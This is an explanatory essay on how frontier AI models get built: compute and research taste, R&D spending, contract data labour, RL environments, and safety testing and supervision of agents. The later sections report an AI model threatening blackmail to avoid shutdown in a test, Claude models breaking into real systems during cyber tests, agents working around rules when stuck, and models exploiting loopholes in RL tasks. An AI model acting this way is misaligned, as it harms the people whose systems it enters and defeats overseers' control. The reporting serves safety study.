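Developers publish much less about how they negotiate for chips, land and power, though a delay in any of these can hold up everyone else. New sites can also be unreliable at first. The Salamandra team trained on a brand-new cluster, where faulty GPUs were more likely and engineers sometimes had to stop for maintenance and performance tests. Chips can sit idle even after a company has bought them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52% in Microsoft's production clusters, partly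 because of cautious rules for allocating GPUs. GPU utilisation is a different measure from MFU.

### Which skills people learn only at scale

A student can learn to write a kernel on one GPU and to split a model on a few servers. Hugging Face's experience suggests that much of the debugging can be learned at small scale too. The data loader's slowdown also appeared on a single server, and the team reproduced the random-number bug with a smaller model. However, the team couldn't discover these faults in a small trial.

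Other problems barely exist on a small cluster. A fault that strikes one chip in ten thousand each day will probably never affect someone with eight chips, but it will stop a 16,000-chip job more than once a day. Nobody in a university laboratory can practise managing power swings of tens of megawatts. In *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote that training at unprecedented scale "invariably surfaces new and interesting systems failure modes". Wan and colleagues add that settings tuned in small tests often work poorly on a large cluster, and that new code can contain errors that appear only in a full-size run.

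Engineers can learn part of this from open reports, but most of those describe runs on a few hundred to a few thousand chips. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write Hugging Face's playbook, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Companies build some of what they learn into recovery software, which new employees can use from their first day but outsiders often can't. To learn how a 10,000-chip run fails, an engineer usually has to work for one of the few organisations that can afford one, and those organisations have good reason to hire people who have already seen such failures.

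## How do researchers decide what to try and what to scale up?

Even with thousands of chips, a developer has far more ideas than it could ever test at full size. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models, drop those that fail and use more computing power to test the rest.

### From an idea to the next large run

Many ideas start as a guess that some change will let a model learn more from the same amount of compute. The researcher trains one small model with the change and another without it. If the change seems to help, the researcher uses ablations to find out which part of it caused the improvement, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes. A change that still helps must also work alongside everyone else's changes before research leads include it in a large run.

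Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablations of this kind on a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They varied one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. A change has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2 if it reaches the same loss with half the compute. Most of the changes had a gain below 2, and some made almost no difference.

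The gains were also smaller when the changes were combined. Multiplying the separate results predicted a total gain of 21.7 over an older network design, but the team measured only 7.9. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so the second adds less. Researchers who plan a large run by multiplying ablation results will overestimate its gains.

Timing also affects the decision. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, pre-training teams have only a few big runs a year and must fit their improvements into those, while post-training teams can add improvements almost continuously. A pre-training idea that misses one run may wait months for the next. The newsletter adds that a company can easily enlarge the teams that acquire data or create tests, but that enlarging the group that makes the final decisions about architecture and data seems impossible.

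At Anthropic, a team called Science of Scaling supplies evidence for decisions about what to try and what to scale up. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, described the work in *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), an interview in Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter. Before running an experiment, the team asks whether the answer would help make Claude smarter or would merely be interesting. It gives the useful results to the people who plan the big runs, so that they can commit compute with less uncertainty.

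### Why small results can mislead

Suppose a team is comparing two training methods, A and B. The table uses invented numbers and shows only the part of the loss that training can remove. The rest remains under any method because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part by 10% with method A and by 15% with method B.

| Compute (smallest trial = 1) | Method A | Method B | Better method |
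|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | A |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.96 | A |
| 100 | 1.62 | 1.66 | A |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.41 | B |
| 10,000 (full run) | 1.31 | 1.20 | B |

In the smallest trial, B needs about seven times as much compute to match A, so a team that looked only at that trial would drop B. At full size, the ratio would be reversed.

Two more trials of each method would have shown A's lead shrinking from 0.30 to 0.16 and then to 0.04. Training both methods at the three smallest sizes takes 222 units of compute, or about 2% of one full run. But A is still ahead at all three sizes, so the team would have to choose B because of the trend, and a lead as small as 0.04 could easily come from chance differences between runs.

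Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such a reversal but don't report a case. They did find a case where one design's lead grew. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at sizes up to 29 million weights. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A researcher who had tested only the easy target would have picked the right design but badly underestimated its advantage.

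The best-known mistake of this kind concerns how to use a bigger compute budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any increase into a larger model and little into more training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models tested and partly to details such as not counting some of the weights. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results in the range Kaplan tested and diverge beyond it, so the original experiments could hardly have revealed the error.

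Uneven tuning can also make the wrong method look better. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than the usual one, Adam, for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite more recent work that found a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. They caution that their own comparison may have the same problem, because few people have studied how to scale LSTMs and better settings might narrow the gap. A new method can also look better than it is if its inventor spends weeks tuning it but leaves the old method on its default settings.

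### What is research taste?

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments that prove worthwhile, and at judging which results to trust. It includes choosing the problem and plan, which most of Owen's interviewees considered decisive.

Choosing a problem means weighing the chance of success against the size of the gain. An idea with a 5% chance of saving 20% of the compute in a $500 million run is worth $5 million on average, as is an idea with a 50% chance of saving 2%. Either would justify a $1 million trial but not a $10 million one. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, but researchers with good taste guess them better than others do.

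A well-designed experiment has at least two possible results that would lead to different decisions. In the example above, a researcher who already expects A to win the smallest trial learns little from running it again, but a trial at 100 times the size could change the plan. Moskovitz says controlled experiments are hard at a frontier company because too many variables change at once. The skill he values most is "knowing what an experiment tells you and what it doesn't tell you".

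Noise makes results harder to interpret. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas really help. Small trials identify 8 of the 10, but 9 of the 90 useless ideas also score well by chance, so more than half of the 17 apparent successes are false. If researchers repeat the trials for those 17 and the odds stay the same, about 6 real successes and 1 false one will remain. The 17 extra runs take little compute compared with training a large model that includes nine useless changes.

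Researchers also have to decide when to stop an experiment. Stopping a hopeless one early frees its chips for other work, but a strict rule for doing so would have eliminated method B. Someone has to judge whether a poor early result means the idea is bad, the code has a bug, or the model is still too small.

These skills matter most when compute is scarce. In a simple example, each researcher has enough compute for 40 full trials. Each real improvement they find makes training 10% more efficient, and the gains multiply.

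| Researcher | Hit rate | Trials started | Improvements found | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker taste | 5% | 40 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| Better taste | 15% | 40 | 6 | 1.8 times |
| Better taste, and stops half of the failures a quarter of the way through | 15% | 59 | about 9 | 2.3 times |

The researcher with the 5% hit rate would need 120 trials to find six improvements. A company with idle chips could run the other 80 trials, but when every team is waiting for the same cluster, they would displace other people's work. AI agents that write code faster don't increase the number of chips available.

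It is hard to say how widely hit rates differ among real researchers, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. A company would have to record who proposed each idea, what the trial cost and what the idea was worth at full scale. Comparing people would still be difficult because colleagues share credit and some take on harder problems. The company would also need records of many trials. If the researchers with hit rates of 5% and 15% ran only ten trials each, the weaker one would find at least as many improvements as the stronger one more than a third of the time.

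People in the field mostly rely on impressions to judge research taste. Moskovitz, for instance, thought that Anthropic's Mythos model had better research taste than any earlier model but was still "not as good as your average researcher". Asked which researchers he meant, he answered, "Maybe at Anthropic." For now, forecasters who assume a particular gap between the best researchers and typical ones have to base its size on opinion.

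### How much compute goes into experiments?

The final training run of a released model is a developer's most visible expense, but only a small part of what it spends on research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total R&D spending from the companies' stock-market listing documents and made their own estimates of what the final runs cost.

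| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Ablations accounted for only part of the 90%, which also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These shares measure spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone looks for a bug.

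The OpenAI figure depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then estimated the cost of each released model. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive, trained on somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $346 million.

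The Chinese figures are uncertain too. MiniMax spent a large part of its final-run money on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Even with generous allowances for error, final runs made up less than half of the spending at all three companies.

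Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what works and skip many failed experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, apparently to train its own models. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

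More recent figures are larger but less detailed. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would reach about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also argues that, counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of Claude. That estimate doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development.

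Individual ideas also take more compute to develop than they used to. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that continues, each failed idea will waste more compute, so good taste in choosing which ideas to try will matter more.

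### Do a few big ideas matter more than many small ones?

The value of a researcher also depends on where progress comes from. In 2024, Anson Ho and his colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 60 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. On those figures, the other improvements multiplied together would account for a factor of nearly 370, which suggests that many smaller ideas had a large combined effect.

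Gundlach and colleagues looked for those smaller gains and mostly couldn't find them. Everything they tested at small scale came to a combined factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They concluded that two changes, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, become more valuable as compute grows. They extended their measured trends to the size of a leading training run in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, they compared contributions on a logarithmic scale. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total, and Chinchilla scaling contributed a factor of 3.7, or about 16%. All the other changes they counted contributed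 a combined factor of 2.6.

This is good evidence against a long list of equally important small improvements. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers by 25% up or down. The exact shares are uncertain, though, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The researchers' total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Better data or many untested improvements could explain the gap, or Ho's estimate could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the estimate may be about ten times too large, because newer models also tend to use more compute and the two effects are hard to separate.

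Another possibility is that much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from scale. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, measured progress would continue for years after 2017 even if nobody had another good idea. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger models with the same modern design appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays fixed at a factor of 2.

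Each view implies a different price for an exceptional researcher:

- If a few big ideas drive progress, somebody who finds the next transformer, or spots its value early, could be worth more than hundreds of colleagues. However, the inventor's employer may not keep the benefit for long, since Google published the transformer and every rival now uses it.
- If many small improvements drive progress, a company needs a large number of competent trials and people who can combine the results. A higher hit rate still pays, but a bigger team with more chips could make up for a missing star.
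- If scale drives progress, chips and the engineers who keep them running matter more than new ideas. Researchers still have to choose which methods to scale, and a mistake costs more as runs grow.

The evidence for pre-training up to 2023 favours a mixture of the first and last views, in which a few big ideas proved useful only at scale. It is a much weaker guide to the work that researchers do now. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, and they cite a 2026 argument by Patel and Han that pre-training progress comes mostly from data. They also left out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering, a change that other researchers have estimated to be equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. Small improvements may matter more in post-training, where teams can add them continuously.

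A company that believed only in scale would still have good reason to pay for researchers' judgement. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about Chinchilla scaling, a developer using Kaplan's scaling rule in 2023 would have had to spend $370 million on a training run to match a $100 million run using Hoffmann's Chinchilla rule.

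## Who supplies the examples, feedback and expert knowledge that models learn from?

Researchers decide how to train a model, but much of the material for post-training comes from people outside the company developing it. Some compare chatbot answers, some grade legal or medical work, and some build RL environments. Most are contractors for data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, so they don't appear in the developers' staff numbers.

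### What do these workers produce?

In a preference comparison, a worker judges several answers to the same request. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example where the request was to summarise an article about parrots. The worker scored each summary from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, and then ranked the summaries from best to worst.

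A written solution, or demonstration, takes longer because the worker has to produce the answer. For example, a worker given the request "Write a story about a wise frog" writes the story, and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning.

A scoring rubric lists what a good answer must contain. It suits work that has no single right answer, such as tax advice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax environments with 1,789 files, includes a case in which a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that either date would qualify for a tax break, but it didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A rubric for this case might give one point for judging each date correctly and two for the warning. Someone who didn't know tax work might not think to include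 the warning in the rubric.

An RL environment with an automatic check needs software as well as a question. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Airbnb. The builder fills it with invented listings, asks the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom home for certain dates, and writes a program that can score any number of attempts without a person checking them.

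### Low-paid labelling in Kenya

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a detector that would keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and future training data. Searching the training data by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, so the labellers were helping to automate that work.

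*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people did the labelling and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said it paid the workers $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and that its fee also covered premises, benefits and supervisors.

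The two sides also disagreed about conditions. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four workers said the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said staff could see therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

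Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories during a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the workers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

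Perrigo had also investigated Sama's work for Facebook. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, that investigation led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and to workers voting to form a union. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and labelling text altogether.

### The 40 people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing website Upwork to help train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that showed how much human feedback could improve a chatbot. Candidates had to pass a test of how well they ranked answers, spotted sensitive content and wrote careful replies to difficult requests.

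The contractors' demonstrations and rankings covered a small number of prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then collected rankings for another 33,000. For each of those 33,000, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Every pair of answers in a ranking could serve as a training example, so one ranking could supply between six and 36 examples.

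OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. The scores are set up so that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores one attempt a point higher than another, it predicts that a person would prefer the higher-scoring attempt 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning for 256,000 attempts and used the reward model to score them all. Otherwise, the contractors would have had to judge every attempt.

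The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72% of the time, and other contractors' choices 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. By that measure, the model predicted a contractor's preference almost as well as another contractor could, which helps explain why routine comparisons were easy to automate.

The reward model could learn only the standards people had applied. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. Different instructions would have produced a different reward model from the same answers.

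Nineteen of the contractors answered OpenAI's anonymous survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, and 37% of respondents had a master's degree, but none had a doctorate. Nobody disagreed that the pay was fair. The survey was voluntary and run by the client, and most of the contractors probably didn't take part, so it can't show that labellers in general were content.

### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

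As models improved, some of their answers became too hard for ordinary labellers to judge. For example, a labeller without legal training might not notice that a well-written memo cites the wrong rule. Data firms therefore began recruiting people with professional experience. Mercor, which started as a recruitment company in 2023, grew especially fast.

Revenue figures for these firms can mislead because the firms often quote annualised revenue, which is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Financial documents seen by The Information show that Mercor's actual revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make AI foundation models.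 Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

Mercor passes most of that money on to its contractors. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 茄子 (2026) puts their share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $2.3 million a day. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) gave a similar figure in *When you go from $2 million a month*, a post on Mercor's website, writing that the company was paying more than $2 million a day to over 30,000 contractors who were active each week.

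Those 30,000 people are mostly part-time. Two million dollars a day is less than $500 a week each, or about ten hours' work at $45 an hour. The same money would pay about 7,800 full-time workers at that rate. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports Mercor's claim to have more than five million experts in its network. If that figure and the 30,000 are both right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts work in a typical week.

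Mercor's rivals are large too, though the evidence for their size varies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, before Meta absorbed most of the company. Surge AI reported $1.2 billion for the same year, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report based on an unnamed source, says Micro1's annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Innodata, a listed company that has to publish its results, had revenue of $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 54% on a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026).

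PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the most recent top rate for expert work. The table compares it with Perrigo's figures and several Mercor rates from Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

| Work | Period | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling violent and sexual text in Kenya | 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 after tax (Sama: $1.46–$3.74) |
| Captioning and rating videos | 2025 | up to $45 |
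| Poets improving a model's grasp of poetry | 2025 | up to $150 |
| Dermatologists advising on a medical tool | 2025 | up to $250 |
| Lawyers training models | October 2026 | $400 |

The later rates are advertised, mostly maximums, and are a poor guide to what contractors earn over a year. The workers also live in countries with very different wages. Even so, contractors now seem to receive a larger share of what the customer pays. Mercor passes on about two-thirds, whereas the Kenyan workers took home 11–16% of the fee OpenAI paid. Part of the difference is that Sama employed its workers and provided offices and benefits, which contractors don't get.

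Better pay hasn't made the work secure or always interesting. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) cites a Business Insider report based on interviews with more than 60 data labellers around the world. The labellers could earn thousands of dollars a month, but often found the work monotonous, chaotic or emotionally draining. At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants, and successful ones must install software that tracks their time. Mercor says the tracking is partly meant to stop contractors from using AI to review AI, which it has caught some of them doing.

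Katie Williams, a contractor who trained as a video editor, applied for what looked like an editing job but ended up writing captions for video clips and rating AI-generated ones. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," she told Mint. A Mercor spokeswoman replied that many of its experts already see AI as inevitable in their field and feel responsible for making the models accurate. She added that people would not run out of meaningful work.

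### Building tasks that a model can't cheat

RL environments need engineers to build the software and people who know the job to write the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that task writers need knowledge of the field and skill at prompting more than training in machine learning. Coding and mathematics came first, but demand is growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

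The hardest part is making sure that a high score means the model really did the task. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the model may find a later version of the code in the project's history and copy the fix. The builder has to remove that version, run the task again and look for other loopholes. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

A task also has to be the right difficulty. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all pass or all fail. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. At 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in a batch of 64 attempts and 92% in a batch of 128. If the model never succeeds, another expert may try the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible.

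Most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few very complex ones cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs roughly $300,000. Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so choosing a worse task to save a few hundred dollars can waste thousands on compute. That may be why Mechanize has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000, as Dataconomy reported.

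Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with vendors that focus on coding and computer use. Both could be right, because the first figure is a possible budget and the second covers only some vendors. Developers build more environments themselves than they used to, partly to keep their training plans secret.

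The founders say that finding experts is fairly easy but checking their work is hard. Managing this work has become a separate job. A researcher at a newer AI company said "the grunt work" was motivating contractors and making sure they weren't just using a chatbot.

### What has replaced some of the labelling?

InstructGPT's reward model took over scoring each new answer. Developers have since replaced more of the human work with AI feedback, in which a general-purpose model judges answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, has a model compare answers using a written list of principles. Other AI judges grade long answers against an expert's rubric.

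Automatic checks remove the need to predict a person's opinion. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, improved most in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. But passing a test doesn't prove that code is well designed. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that some passing solutions are much better than others.

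Synthetic data has replaced some human-written examples. Developers can save a model's successful attempts in an environment and use them as demonstrations for later training. Micro1 now sells video descriptions produced entirely by software, which are very similar to the captioning Williams did for Mercor. It can sell the same data to several customers, and its gross margin on these ready-made products is 80–90%.

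| Substitute | Work it takes over | Work that remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scoring each new answer | Ranking examples, and ranking more as the model changes |
| AI judge | Comparing or grading answers | Writing principles and rubrics; checking a sample of the grades |
| Synthetic data | Writing examples | Choosing what to generate and looking for errors |
| Automatic check | Marking code, mathematics and other testable work | Building tasks, closing loopholes and replacing tasks that become too easy |

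### Did the total amount of human work fall?

The human work needed for each piece of feedback has clearly fallen. Suppose an expert takes ten hours to build a task with an automatic check, and a model attempts it 2,000 times. At six minutes per attempt, a person would need 200 hours to grade them all, so the automatic check saves 190 hours after subtracting the time spent building the task. But a developer that wants 20,000 such tasks still needs 200,000 hours of expert work, which would take a team the size of InstructGPT's two and a half years full-time.

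A developer may discard a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time, and ask for a harder one. Each better model therefore creates demand for new tasks that fewer people are qualified to write.

Spending on outside data work has risen sharply, but hours could still have fallen if the work moved to better-paid people. Mercor's figures make a fall in expert hours very unlikely. Even if all its contractors earned $250 an hour, $2 million a day would buy 8,000 hours of work daily. OpenAI says its contracts with Sama were worth about $150,000, which would have bought 12,000 hours in total at the agreed rate. This comparison shows how large expert work has become, but it can't measure the change across the industry because Mercor serves many customers and Sama's contracts covered one project.

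Nobody has published a count of low-paid labelling hours before and after these substitutes arrived. Those hours may have fallen sharply, and some of the people who lost them won't have been qualified for the new jobs. The evidence suggests that paid human work grew overall and moved towards harder tasks, but that the gains and losses went to different people. AI budgets were growing quickly over this period, so some of the increase in work would probably have happened without automation.

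The expert work may shrink too. Some researchers think RL environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs these environments. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to less than half, and Mercor's revenue would have to grow by about 50% for their total pay to stay the same.

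## Who tests the models and oversees the agents that help build them?

Once a model is trained, other people have to test whether it works and is safe to release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the safety work into security (preventing theft or sabotage of models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (preventing models from causing harm by themselves) and policy. As agents take on more of the development work, staff also have to supervise them.

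### Designing tests

A test needs tasks, a scoring rule and enough attempts to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while a test with 3,000 has a 95% chance. Test designers therefore need statistics and software engineering as well as knowledge of the subject.

Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Newton Cheng, who led cybersecurity testing at Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in late 2024, launched a thousand copies of an AI program and told each to hack a simulated target, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Testers need scientists for biology and chemistry. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compares models with PhD-level experts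 at writing laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment.

Testing whether a model would deceive people or resist control is closer to experimental psychology. In July 2025, the institute complained that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. It compared them with 1970s studies that claimed to show chimpanzees using sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail, so the result shows that the model was capable of it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

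Some alignment researchers also investigate why a model misbehaved. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its researchers are now rerunning the models, changing one detail of the situation at a time. They are also using interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, to find out whether the models had identified the systems as real. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it gets stuck.

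### Moving engineers to security

Security staff protect the model weights from theft and limit what people and agents can access. Much of this is ordinary IT work, such as managing accounts and networks, but the job now also requires understanding how agents behave. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and led an effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

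Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Together they reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure.

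Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these moves alongside the company's response to the July incidents, but they began three months earlier, as Fortune (2026) also notes. The moves were temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic could spare 150 people in an emergency, but that figure is a poor guide to the permanent size of its security staff.

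### From test results to a release

Someone has to turn the test results into an argument about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside organizations supply some of the evidence, as they did for the GPT-6 Astra system card. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a broader document about the dangers of its models, shows these arguments more clearly.

The decision to raise the stated level of risk was "genuinely contested" inside Anthropic, with senior people on both sides, according to Claude's comments on the report. Anthropic published those comments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report anyway.

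METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it did not, and it removed nothing.

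METR had far more material, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A reviewer may also object to the reasoning behind a conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey whose sample size, wording and level of detail made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Spotting such flaws takes training in research methods rather than hacking skill.

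### Supervising 30,000 agents

Mint reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Before an agent starts, people have to decide which files, machines and websites it may use.

Anthropic now asks organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models to state the limits in every prompt. Each limit should be an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the prompts falsely claimed that Claude had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Testers should also check that the task is possible, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around the rules.

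People then have to review what the agents produce. Code review is the most familiar example, but RL environments need review too, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. A person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged. In April, the company froze changes for about a month so that the environments' owners could test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, and each flagged environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed real faults as false alarms, so Anthropic is tightening the rules for ignoring a warning.

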